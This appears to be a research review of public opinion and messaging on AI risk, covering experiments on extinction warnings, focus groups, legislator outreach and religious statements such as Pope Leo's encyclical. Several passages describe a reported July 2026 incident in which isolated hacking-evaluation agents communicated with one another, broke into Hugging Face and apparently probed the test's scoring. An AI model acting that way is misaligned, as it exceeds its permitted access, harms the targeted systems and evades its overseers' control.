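An experiment would answer this better than polls alone. In the summer of 2026, 68% said the government had done too little. That gives a baseline, but so much else has happened in AI since then that a later change could have many causes. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about the accord or about something else, then ask whether they support a law requiring safety tests. Some descriptions could mention that the accord has no legal force and others could leave this out. Researchers could also vary how much of the industry had signed, using an invented agreement to avoid misleading people about the real one.

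If support fell in such an experiment, the drop could be reasonable, because people have less reason to demand a law if voluntary controls really do make AI safer. But the accord might also have reassured them falsely. To tell which, researchers would also need to know whether the companies keep their promises, which they can't learn from a survey of the public.

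## Do warnings of extinction move people to act?

Campaigners for binding AI laws need the public to demand them, but disagree about whether warning of human extinction helps. Some think people should hear about the worst outcome because it is the main reason to regulate AI. Others think most people stop listening, and that a campaign should begin with jobs, children or the local data centre. Experiments show fairly clearly that extinction warnings make people think AI is riskier. It is much less certain that the warnings lead people to act, because most studies measured only opinions.

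### Do extinction headlines crowd out other worries?

Critics complain that extinction warnings distract the public from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. They add that this suits technology companies, which would rather discuss a speculative future than their current products. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* tested the complaint in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants read headlines about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits, and a control group read none.

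The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on concern about immediate harms were less consistent.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can AI cause them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| How likely are they? (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
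| How big would their impact be? (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 is clearly distinguishable from chance after adjustment for the large number of tests. The drop of 0.42, the best evidence for distraction, narrowly misses the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The larger third experiment addressed the same question and found no drop. Half of the second experiment's participants were British and all of the third's were American, so distraction could still be a problem in Britain. Overall, though, extinction headlines seem unlikely to do much damage to campaigns against present harms.

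Participants thought AI was less likely to cause existential harm than immediate harm, such as misinformation, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Someone who pictured the end of humanity would almost certainly think it worse than misinformation. Participants may have rated both near the top of the scale, leaving little room for a difference, or they may not have taken extinction literally.

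Hoes and Gilardi also asked about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI development, and in their second experiment they asked about AI policies. The article's main text doesn't report these results, so its conclusion is about worry rather than action.

### A talk at Harvard

A talk allows much more time to make the case than a headline does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

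For the main question, people chose one of seven ranges to estimate how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range (midpoint 50%) to the 60–80% range (midpoint 70%), but the mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The mean gives a better idea of how far the audience moved, because a median can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle cross a boundary.

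People who had heard little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of these 15 raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average gain of 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Newcomers probably have less settled opinions, and ten experts are too few to show that experts find the case weak.

The lack of a control group matters less here than usual, because little else was likely to change these people's minds in about an hour. A bigger concern is that some may have raised their answer to be agreeable after hearing a speaker argue for high risk, although the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely if people who changed their answer tended to raise it than if they were equally likely to raise or lower it. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but politeness could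 produce the same pattern. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to skip the second, the results exaggerate the change.

The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Soares gave the talk and was also an author of the study, so he had an interest in the result. The study suggests that people willing to spend an evening at a talk about extinction aren't put off by the subject, but they weren't asked what they would do afterwards.

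### Jobs first, extinction last

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last.

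The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling, which kept them from rating every message highly. Each participant saw each message a little over three times on average.

In this invented example, ten people each see the same four messages once. The simplest score for a message is its "most" picks minus its "least" picks, divided by the number of times it appeared. The last two columns show how many people might sign a petition after reading only that message, if 10% would sign without reading anything.

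| Message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score | Would sign, case A | Would sign, case B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | +0.4 | 18% | 11% |
| Children | 3 | 1 | +0.2 | 16% | 10% |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | −0.2 | 14% | 8% |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | −0.4 | 13% | 6% |

The scores don't show whether the message about extinction raises or lowers signatures, because people compared the messages only with each other. The same scores fit case A, where every message works and this one raises signatures by 3 percentage points, and case B, where it lowers them by 4. The scores add up to zero, so some must be negative even if every message is persuasive.

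A low rank therefore doesn't show that a message has no effect, so Trippenbach and colleagues go further than their data allow when they call existential risk messages "ineffective". The average can also hide a minority who respond differently, such as the one person in the example who found the extinction message the most compelling of the four.

People may also misjudge what would move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a 2026 climate study in which people said they wanted gentle, polite messages. When the researchers tested messages on 350,000 people, urgent instructions worked better. Pictures of nearby floods also worked well, which gives some support for showing concrete harms.

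The theme scores depend partly on wording, since each theme had only three messages. One message about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality lowered the mental-health average. The results for weapons of mass destruction also don't fit well with the idea that people respond only to harms they have experienced. Few Americans have lived through such an attack, though most can picture one. The researchers suggest that worries about global security helped these messages.

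Any advantage that warnings about jobs have may not lead to political action. In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

### A British trial with a real petition

The Social Change Lab trial of March 2026 is a better test of whether warnings lead people to act, because it randomly assigned people to read about different harms and gave them a real petition to sign. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group said it wanted to study a "mobilization gap", in which most people are concerned about AI and favour stronger rules but few join a campaign.

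The available results come second-hand from *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants had signed a petition for AI regulation by the end.

The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers scaled the index to the highest-scoring harm. If so, extinction's score of 14 shows how it compared with environmental damage, not how many people it moved. The essay also doesn't break down the signatures by harm, so we can't tell from them whether readers of the extinction text signed less often than other readers, or more often than people who had read nothing.

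The proposal planned eight groups. If the trial kept all eight, each had about 430 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations between two harms most of the time. The gap between the top and bottom of the index is therefore more reliable than the order in the middle.

Extinction ranked last in two tests that used different methods in different countries. A short text about extinction probably motivates the average person less than one about a more concrete harm. But both tests took place before the summer of 2026, when campaigners gained a much better example of AI systems getting out of control.

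### Using the Hugging Face incident as a message

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested on their hacking ability. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

In the second script that Engagious tested on focus groups, the incident replaced the warnings by AI executives, and conservatives who had dismissed those warnings began to find catastrophe plausible. The firm had expected that it would be enough to talk first about problems people already recognised, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, and use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks. It had not foreseen that people would also need a real example.

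This suggests that a little encouragement won't turn worry about jobs into worry about catastrophe, as some campaigners assume. But people do seem able to engage with loss of control, since a real case horrified many participants.

Trippenbach and colleagues fear that films such as *The Terminator* make an AI takeover seem like entertainment. Participants in the second round also mentioned *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. By then they had a real incident to compare with the films, and the script had included an admission that the risk sounded like a Hollywood film. The familiar stories may have helped them understand the incident instead of giving them a reason to dismiss it.

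Engagious doesn't report how many people took part, and people in a focus group influence one another. The firm also made other changes between rounds. It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because users didn't think it was true of themselves. The replacement, that AI is dehumanising, scored much better, and some of the improvement could come from that change. The effect may also fade because the story grows old or because most people, unlike these participants, will already have heard it.

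A campaigner who uses the story also has to tell it accurately. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. A campaigner who says they were seeking freedom or power would be claiming more than METR did, and anyone who checked would have reason to distrust the rest of the message.

### The argument for starting with near-term harms

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a campaign should start with harms people already care about. Voters rank AI low among their concerns, so campaigners first need to make it matter more to them, which three years of prominent extinction warnings have not done. Warnings about harm to jobs and children might succeed, and the laws people demand to protect them could also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

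Trippenbach and colleagues cite Google searches as evidence that extinction warnings fail to move people. Searches for "AI extinction" rose in May 2023, when leading researchers and executives signed a statement on extinction risk, but stayed rare. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and the lawsuit over his use of an AI chatbot. But search volume partly reflects press coverage, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't predict lasting mobilisation.

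Trippenbach and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for why warnings of extinction may not move people to act. They say people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have known. The first claim rests on terror management theory, which has fared badly in recent replications. The second matters because AI progress could speed up if systems can help to build better ones, and people who expect steady change will think the warnings exaggerated. Trippenbach and colleagues say that nobody has directly tested their explanation on messages about AI.

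Nuclear war is a counterexample, since it could also kill nearly everyone and yet led to a mass movement. They credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, with affecting public opinion and policy. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. The claim is then narrower and more plausible, because it allows that people can respond to a threat to everyone if they have something real to compare it with. The Hugging Face break-in was far smaller in scale than Hiroshima, but it seems to have given the focus groups a similar reference point.

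*extinction risk is not the right first sentence* supports the same strategy by comparing two campaigns. In February 2026, about 300 people came to a London protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk. It was the group's largest protest so far. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project was cancelled.

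The two cases differ in more than the harm at issue. Signing a petition is easier than going to a march. A town can also refuse a building permit, and residents can see whether they have won, while a march in London cannot stop companies in California from training a model. The people in Pennsylvania may have acted because they expected to succeed, not because local harms matter more to them than extinction. A fair test would ask people to do something equally easy and equally likely to work for each cause.

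The essay also says Seismic found that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Seismic's researchers describe that concern as steady at about 60%, so campaigners shouldn't rely on the claim that extinction warnings have coincided with a sharp fall in concern.

### Would support carry over to catastrophic risk?

The most doubtful step in the argument is the claim that a law about jobs or children could also protect against catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues call this extra protection a "spillover". Public anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to compulsory safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, and regulators could later use the same powers against larger dangers. They argue that environmental policy grew in a similar way, when separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy came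 together under one name.

The founder's essay gives a British example. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had pushed to her. Her story was initially about children and social media, but it contributed to the Online Safety Act, which gave platforms wide duties and set up oversight that ministers can extend. According to the essay, the overlap between such laws and the rules needed for the most advanced AI is the least proven part of its case.

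The doubt is reasonable, because the Act expanded only to cover more kinds of online harm. People who want protection from a near-term harm may be satisfied with a law that addresses only that harm. Parents might stop campaigning once chatbots have an age limit, and residents might stop once a developer moves its data centre to another county. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves warn that a campaign could stall at age restrictions or symbolic bans, or provoke the industry into organising against it.

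Even a law that makes AI testing compulsory might not address loss of control. It could require only a check on whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, which would not show whether a group of agents would break out of a closed environment. Somebody has to insist on the second test, and few of a campaign's supporters will know to do so if the campaign has never mentioned loss of control.

The focus group results are somewhat encouraging for the strategy. In the first round, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems for risks, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch", all of which could help if developers lost control of a system. So people may not need to fear extinction to accept measures against it. But the participants were responding to a list written by Engagious, and accepting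 a policy is much easier than campaigning for it.

A campaign can also talk about both extinction and present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that extinction headlines don't consistently reduce concern about present harms, so mentioning catastrophe may do little harm to a campaign about children. The campaign could still lose some allies, since some people who worry about AI's present harms think the extinction argument is wrong and wouldn't want to support it.

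Nobody seems to have tested directly whether messages about children also lead people to act on loss of control. Researchers could randomly assign people to a message about children, the same message with a sentence linking it to loss of control, a message about extinction, or no message. They could then offer everyone two petitions, one for an age limit on chatbots and one for tests of whether AI systems can escape human control. If the plain message about children raised signatures only for the age limit, campaigners would know they had to make the link themselves.

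### Anger at powerful companies

Anger was linked to action in the British trial, which suggests that whether a harm moves people may depend partly on whom they can blame for it, although the trial didn't vary anger itself. According to the founder's essay, people were also more likely to act when a harm was happening now or threatened others they felt responsible for. Social Change Lab had emphasised anger before it ran the trial, in an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025). The group listed five ingredients of a successful movement, with grievances first, and called anger the most obvious one.

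A campaign has plenty of distrust to draw on. In Seismic's five-country survey, 42% said AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% said they do. One focus group participant in Illinois complained that the "tech bros" see only dollar signs. *UK Compass*, a British report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, quotes a former teacher in Lancashire who said AI was "for those people up there". The report found that the public overwhelmingly wants more active regulation.

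But resentment of the rich isn't enough to make a message persuasive. Inequality was among the weaker themes in the MaxDiff test, although people aged 25 to 34 responded to it more strongly than other age groups did. Campaigners may need to say what a particular company did and whom it hurt. Data centres suit this approach well, because residents can name the developer and see their own electricity bills.

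Anger could do harm if it turned AI into a party issue. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports on the experiment with Change.org petitions and concludes that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. The experiment concerned AI's economic effects, not extinction, but the finding may apply more widely. Data centres already have opponents in both American parties, and a campaign that blamed one party could lose half of them.

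Nobody seems to have tested whether extinction warnings could direct anger at companies. The first focus-group script used the executives' warnings as expert testimony. A script that presented the warnings as an admission of recklessness might have persuaded more conservatives, or conservatives might have dismissed it for the same reason.

### Taking extinction directly to legislators

Campaigners can also warn politicians directly instead of the public. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI systems, warned British politicians about catastrophe. According to the founder's essay, a team of three persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to publicly support AI safety measures. The founder argues elsewhere in the essay against leading with extinction, and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate this success.

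Legislators differ from the public in ways that matter for the theory of fear appeals. A voter who hears that AI could end humanity may feel that she can do nothing about it. A member of Parliament who hears the same warning has much higher self-efficacy, because she can ask a question, sign a statement or amend a bill. Unlike someone reading a headline, she also has time to raise objections in a private meeting, as the audience at Harvard did.

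Trippenbach and colleagues' premise that elites decide the issues voters rank low is another reason to approach legislators. If it is right, persuading a few members of the elite could achieve more than persuading thousands of voters. But the AI industry can lobby them too, with far more money. According to the essay, AI companies and their allies held over 530 ministerial-level meetings in Britain and outnumbered all other voices by 8.7 to 1.

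A hundred parliamentarians is an impressive figure for three people, but it doesn't show that extinction was the best message. The essay doesn't say how many politicians ControlAI approached, and nobody compared its briefings with similar ones about children or jobs. Politicians also risk little by declaring support when no vote is due. The British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on the most advanced AI systems. To pass one, ControlAI's supporters in Parliament may need voters who care about the issue. On present evidence, those voters are more likely to come from campaigns about jobs, children and data centres.

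## What do religious and spiritual messages about AI risk say?

Churches can reach many voters who would never join a campaign about AI. The National Council of the Churches of Christ in the USA alone has 37 member denominations with about 30 million people, according to Episcopal News Service's *National Council of Churches adopts 4 statements on range of pressing issues* (2026). Since 2025 the pope, evangelical leaders and an interfaith coalition have called for limits on AI. They write mostly about human dignity, children and work, though some also warn of machines that nobody can control.

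### Pope Leo's encyclical

The most prominent of these messages is *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), the first encyclical of Pope Leo XIV. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. In that earlier encyclical, Leo XIII responded to the industrial revolution by defending workers and arguing that the state should protect them. The date suggests that Leo XIV sees AI as a similar upheaval and expects governments to act.

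Leo warns about what people may do to one another with AI. In passages quoted in a *Wall Street Journal* column that Mint republished, he compares the present to the Tower of Babel, the Genesis story of people who tried to secure power and stability by building a tower to heaven. He writes that the temptation is to build "a future that excludes God and reduces the other to a means". He also warns of more concrete dangers, including automated killing and the extraction of personal data, according to The Blaze's *They met top tech experts behind closed doors* (2026).

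Leo judges these dangers by the standard of human dignity. He says that new forms of dehumanisation threaten that dignity and that people have a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human", in a sentence that the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) quotes in its list of ten steps for AI.

Leo's message of hope differs from reassurance because it asks people to work. According to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Magnifica Humanitas*, when Leo presented the encyclical he asked his listeners to "stay awake" and, as "artisans of hope", to keep building "the worksite of our time". This fits the story of Babel, since Leo objects to a particular kind of building and wants people to build something else.

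Finally, according to The Dialog's *Pope Leo calls for AI safeguards* (2026), Leo asks for AI to be "regulated in such a way" as to respect human dignity. Catholics who agree still need to know which laws to support, and the American bishops have been more specific. In June 2025, they sent Congress the principles and policy recommendations described in USCCB's *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity*. According to The Blaze, they asked for human oversight of employment decisions and weapons systems, protection for children online, and public accountability when governments use AI. In September 2026, more than a dozen bishops met members of Congress and urged them to pass measures such as the Kids Online Safety Act.

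Most of these requests concern near-term harm. A journalist asked Pope Leo directly about catastrophe on 28 September 2026, on his flight back from France. He replied that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night, but that people should take the experts' concerns seriously and he didn't think they were "fake news". It is unusual for a public warning to treat a threat as credible while saying the speaker isn't frightened by it, and some Catholics may mainly remember the reassurance.

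### What evangelical leaders have asked for

About a dozen prominent American evangelicals were more explicit about loss of control in a 2025 letter to President Trump, *Christianity in the Age of AI: An Appeal for Wise Leadership*. The Christian Post reports that they were optimistic about AI but also acknowledged the dangers of "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that no one knows how to control". The signatories, who included Johnnie Moore, president of the Congress of Christian Leaders, and Samuel Rodriguez, who leads a national organisation of Hispanic Christians, hailed Trump as the "AI president" and called for an advisory council.

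The flattery may have been meant to get Trump to listen, because a politician may listen to a warning from his supporters that he would ignore from his opponents. It doesn't seem to have changed Trump's mind about the danger, since he has called concerns about AI going rogue a "hoax".

The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) grounds its October 2026 policy statement on AI in Genesis 1:26–27, where God creates human beings in his own image. From this the NAE concludes that the development, deployment and regulation of AI must all uphold every person's dignity, and that wise state and federal policies are among the most critical ways to do so. In 2025 it joined other faith leaders in asking Congress not to ban states from regulating AI. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposed ban, but many secular groups and state officials had also opposed it, so the vote doesn't show how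 much influence the faith leaders had.

Walter Kim, the association's president, writes in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026) that AI brings "transformational opportunities", but the moral outlook needed to direct them won't appear by itself, so people must "shape AI before it shapes us". Unlike a plain promise of cures, this message gives readers who hope for the benefits a reason to want someone to steer the technology.

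Some messages are meant for believers rather than legislators. Yaffee (2026) reports in *‘No machine bears the image of God’* that in November 2026 the Alabama Baptist State Board of Missions reminded its members that AI is a tool and doesn't supersede faith in God or the Bible. The danger here is that people will trust a machine when they should trust God. That worry could matter a great deal to a congregation without leading its members to support safety tests for AI.

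Churches can be interested in AI without making it their top priority. At its October 2026 meeting, the National Council of Churches approved statements on religious freedom, a livestreamed execution, the humanitarian situation in Cuba and voting rights. AI was discussed at a breakfast, and a longer meeting was planned for early 2027. Similarly, in the opinion polls, many people are concerned about AI but few name it as their most important issue.

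### Agreement between faiths

Jewish leaders have made similar demands. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* describes a statement that leaders of both faiths signed in Rome in October 2025, at a summit hosted by the American Security Foundation. They urged developers to preserve human dignity, prevent harm and keep AI under human control. The signatories included Kim, Moore and the Israeli writer Micah Goodman.

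The statement has five principles: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good. The National Association of Evangelicals reports that faith leaders reaffirmed them in Athens around the time the encyclical appeared. Most of these principles could appear in a secular ethics statement. That makes it easy for people of different faiths to sign, but believers who hear only the principles may not see what their religion adds.

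The Rome Call for AI Ethics, an earlier statement, has signatories from a wider range of religions. It began at the Vatican in 2020, with Microsoft and IBM among the first to sign. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed it in 2023, and leaders of Asian religions, including Buddhists, signed it at a meeting in Hiroshima in 2024.

### Five ways to use religion in a message

Religion can serve several purposes in a message about AI. These invented sentences show how a preacher might use it to support a law requiring safety tests.

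| What religion contributes | Invented message |
| --- | --- |
| Moral authority | "The Church has studied human nature for two thousand years, and it asks Congress to require safety tests." |
| Human dignity | "God made every person in his image, so no company may gamble with our lives. Ask Congress to require safety tests." |
| Duty or vocation | "God calls us to protect our neighbours, whether or not we win. Ask Congress to require safety tests." |
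| Trust in providence | "God has not abandoned us to our machines, so take heart and ask Congress to require safety tests." |
| End-times prophecy | "Scripture foretold a power like this one. Make sure you are ready." |

The last message doesn't mention Congress, because a law seems unlikely to stop something God has foretold. The possible effects of each kind of message, described below, are inferences from the theory of fear, hope and efficacy, not experimental findings.

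**Moral authority.** Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, who chairs the American bishops' task force on AI, told his colleagues that the Church has something Silicon Valley can't engineer, "over 2,000 years of wisdom on the human person". *US Catholic bishops new AI task force urges regulation, worker protections* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes this speech and a video in which Cantú says bishops "don't know much" about technology but are learning quickly. An appeal to authority could encourage action among people who distrust technology executives and can't follow the technical arguments. It could fail with people who don't accept the authority, or who accept it on religious matters but not on technology.

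How a church writes its message may also affect its authority. In October 2026 Swiss Catholic, Protestant and evangelical leaders published joint guidelines on AI. In The Pillar's *Concern for humanity, relationships drives Swiss religious leaders’ AI guidelines* (2026), a spokesperson for the bishops confirms that the churches used AI for research, editing and translation, and says people made the theological judgements and took responsibility for the text. This is consistent with the guidelines, under which AI may support human work but people must not hand over their judgement to it. Even so, some worshippers may not like to learn that their church used AI to help write its warning about AI.

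**Human dignity.** If every person has a worth that can't be measured in money, a company can't justify risking people's lives by pointing to profits or even cures. This argument could strengthen support for strict rules, and it applies equally to a child harmed by a chatbot and to a danger to everyone alive. But the belief that only people bear God's image could make a warning about superintelligence harder to accept. Archbishop Paul Coakley, the president of the bishops' conference, calls AI "a faint reflection of human intelligence", and someone might conclude from this that it could never overpower humanity. A campaigner speaking to a religious audience could use the Hugging Face incident to show that a system can break into computers without a soul or anything like human understanding.

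**Duty or vocation.** The Swiss leaders reject stories of both "salvation" and "doom" through AI. They think the deepest danger is that people will give up their freedom and responsibility, either because they believe the technology's course is inevitable or because the technology makes life easier. A duty to resist this doesn't depend on the odds of success, so it could keep people going when their campaign seems to be losing. Secular messages about purpose make a similar appeal.

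However, people can often do their duty in private. In a commentary on the encyclical and a 2023 Southern Baptist resolution, The Washington Stand argues that parents can't delegate the teaching of truth and wisdom to algorithms, and that current policy decisions deserve attention. A mother who acts only on the first point might keep chatbots out of her house and feel that she has done what God asked of her. In Witte's terms, she has high self-efficacy and is dealing with a real danger, but she has done nothing to constrain AI companies.

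**Trust in providence.** An evangelical statement of principles from 2019 declared that "Christians must not fear the future", as The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage* (2019) reports. Trust in God could make a frightening message bearable, so that people keep listening. It could also reassure them into doing nothing, if they conclude that God will deal with AI. The statement's supporters evidently didn't mean that believers should leave everything to God, since they wanted the Church to engage with AI and the statement's 12 articles covered public policy, among other subjects.

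In the climate surveys, people who thought nature or technology would solve the problem were less willing to act politically, which is some reason to worry about passive trust. But those questions weren't about God. A Christian may also believe that God works through the people who write to Congress, in which case her trust would give her a reason to write.

**End-times prophecy.** Believers who see AI as part of the world's final events might resist technologies that seem to fit the prophecy. Someone who connects surveillance with the rule of the beast in Revelation, for example, could oppose facial recognition or compulsory digital identification more stubbornly than privacy campaigners do. Prophecy could equally make politics seem pointless, because believers expect the events to happen regardless of what lawmakers do.

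### A sermon and a prayer

In the column republished by Mint, Tim Higgins describes a sermon that Joseph Hutchinson, a 74-year-old Baptist pastor, gave in Orangeburg, South Carolina, in 2026. Hutchinson warned that "AI wants to be God" and said AI surveillance would add to the power at work in Revelation's apocalypse. He was responding to questions from his congregation of about 150. In roughly 50 years of preaching, he said, he had heard more anxiety about AI than about wars or the economy.

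The sermon contains a severe threat, but Hutchinson doesn't ask anyone to restrain AI. He hopes it will find cures, and he agrees with Trump that America shouldn't slow down and let China get ahead. He told Higgins that what he sees coming "doesn't scare" him, but that it bothers him for the sake of people who aren't ready. He expects believers to escape the worst of it in the rapture, when God takes them up to heaven.

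Witte's model fits this sermon well. A frightened listener is told to put herself right with God, which she can do and which, if she shares Hutchinson's faith, she believes will work. She can therefore act on the danger as she understands it and has no need to avoid or deny it. But a researcher who measured the response by counting letters to legislators would conclude that the sermon had no effect.

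Secular warnings may even reinforce this reading of events. Hutchinson says that the more people hear others "projecting doom and despair", the more they conclude that the preacher and the Bible were right. A campaigner who warns of extinction to show that a law is urgently needed could strengthen such a listener's belief that the end is near.

Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, also expects divine help, but he combines his faith with political activism. He leads Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. In KALW's *Finding faith in the fight against artificial super intelligence* (2026), he prays that God, the saints and the angels will guide Pope Leo in leading humanity to "victory over artificial super intelligence". He says that slow progress can be frightening and depressing, and that others in the group lose hope, but he doesn't because he believes "God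 wants us to succeed".

Both men believe that God is in control, but Hutchinson expects believers to be rescued from the disaster, while Hall expects God to help people prevent it. One interview can't show whether Hall is typical of religious activists. If he is, faith could supply some of the response efficacy that a frightening message takes away. It could also keep activists loyal to tactics that aren't working, because people who believe God wants them to win needn't see failure so far as a sign that they will lose.

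Hall's route into activism also involved more than a message. After years as an atheist, he had turned to Catholicism, his mother's faith, and a priest told him that he would find God through other people. He started going to political events to meet people and came across Stop AI. The new pope began talking about AI at around the same time, which seemed to Hall "divinely inspired". Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, told Higgins that churches are good at giving people a "vehicle" for promoting their idea of the common good. Unlike a newspaper article about AI, a congregation can also quickly introduce people to others they could act with.

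### How AI safety groups work with faith communities

Some AI safety organisations have approached religious groups. The Future of Life Institute runs a programme to help traditional religions express their own concerns and hopes about AI. Its October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI, signed the statement. The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, has appeared on the National Association of Evangelicals' podcast.

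The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank focused on the security risks of new technology, works with AI and Faith, a network of religious thinkers and technologists. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group led by the former Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser, also reaches out to faith communities. Its conservative connections may help it persuade people who would distrust a warning from a Silicon Valley researcher.

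Safety groups can offer clergy technical knowledge, which Cantú's remark suggests some clergy want. Clergy can then decide for themselves how their tradition applies to AI risk. If a group instead asked them to repeat a finished message about extinction, a congregation might notice that its pastor suddenly sounded like a campaigner. If the group was also paying for the work, people could fairly question whether the message was the pastor's own.

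### When AI companies meet the clergy

AI companies are also increasingly seeking input from religious leaders as their executives debate how to develop morally good models, Associated Press reports. In September 2026, about seven technology experts from four companies spent two and a half hours with roughly 30 American bishops. Cantú told Religion News Service about the meeting, according to The Blaze, but the meeting's rules limited what he could disclose about who said what. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended the encyclical's presentation in May, according to Wikipedia's article on *Magnifica Humanitas*.

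Such meetings may be public relations, and the companies have a motive. Higgins describes a risk that they will alienate religious Americans, some of whom already dislike data centres and surveillance cameras. A photograph with a bishop could make a company look responsible with very little effort.

AI companies may also want to change what churches teach. The *New York Times* reported in 2026 that Anthropic had unsuccessfully lobbied the Vatican to change its view on whether AI could be conscious. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, tried to distance his company from the report, writing that he was "very uncomfortable" with people ascribing "religious force" to AI models and calling it a real safety issue. As a rival, Altman had something to gain from the contrast, but his worry that people might surrender their judgement to AI is close to what the Swiss churches say.

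The companies don't seem to have gained much goodwill, which is the best reply to the suspicion. A private meeting produces little publicity, and the bishops later asked Congress for safeguards. In November they also approved investment guidelines that bar their conference from investing in companies whose AI technologies fail to safeguard human dignity. Clergy who want to influence how companies build AI have to talk to them at some point, and what they learn may help them argue for regulation.

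But this reply is a better defense of the bishops than of the companies. A company could attend hoping to soften its critics and fail. It would be better evidence of good faith if a company, at the clergy's request, did something to its own disadvantage, such as delaying a product. The confidentiality that lets experts speak candidly to bishops also makes it hard for outsiders to know whether the bishops asked for such a change.

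## Do religious messages change how people respond to AI?

Many Americans agree with what Pope Leo says about AI, but nobody seems to have shown that he changed their minds. It appears that no published experiment has had people read *Magnifica Humanitas*, his 2026 encyclical, and that no survey has questioned people before and after its release to measure its effect. The direct evidence is a poll from the week after the release, some general surveys of opinion on AI, and reports from legislatures.

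### Agreement with ideas that happened to be the Pope's

The Vatican released the encyclical on 25 May 2026. From 29 May to 1 June, *The Economist* and the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,604 adult US citizens. According to YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect the economy negatively than positively* (2026), 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly. YouGov also asked whether people agreed with five statements about AI, two of which it had adapted from the Pope.

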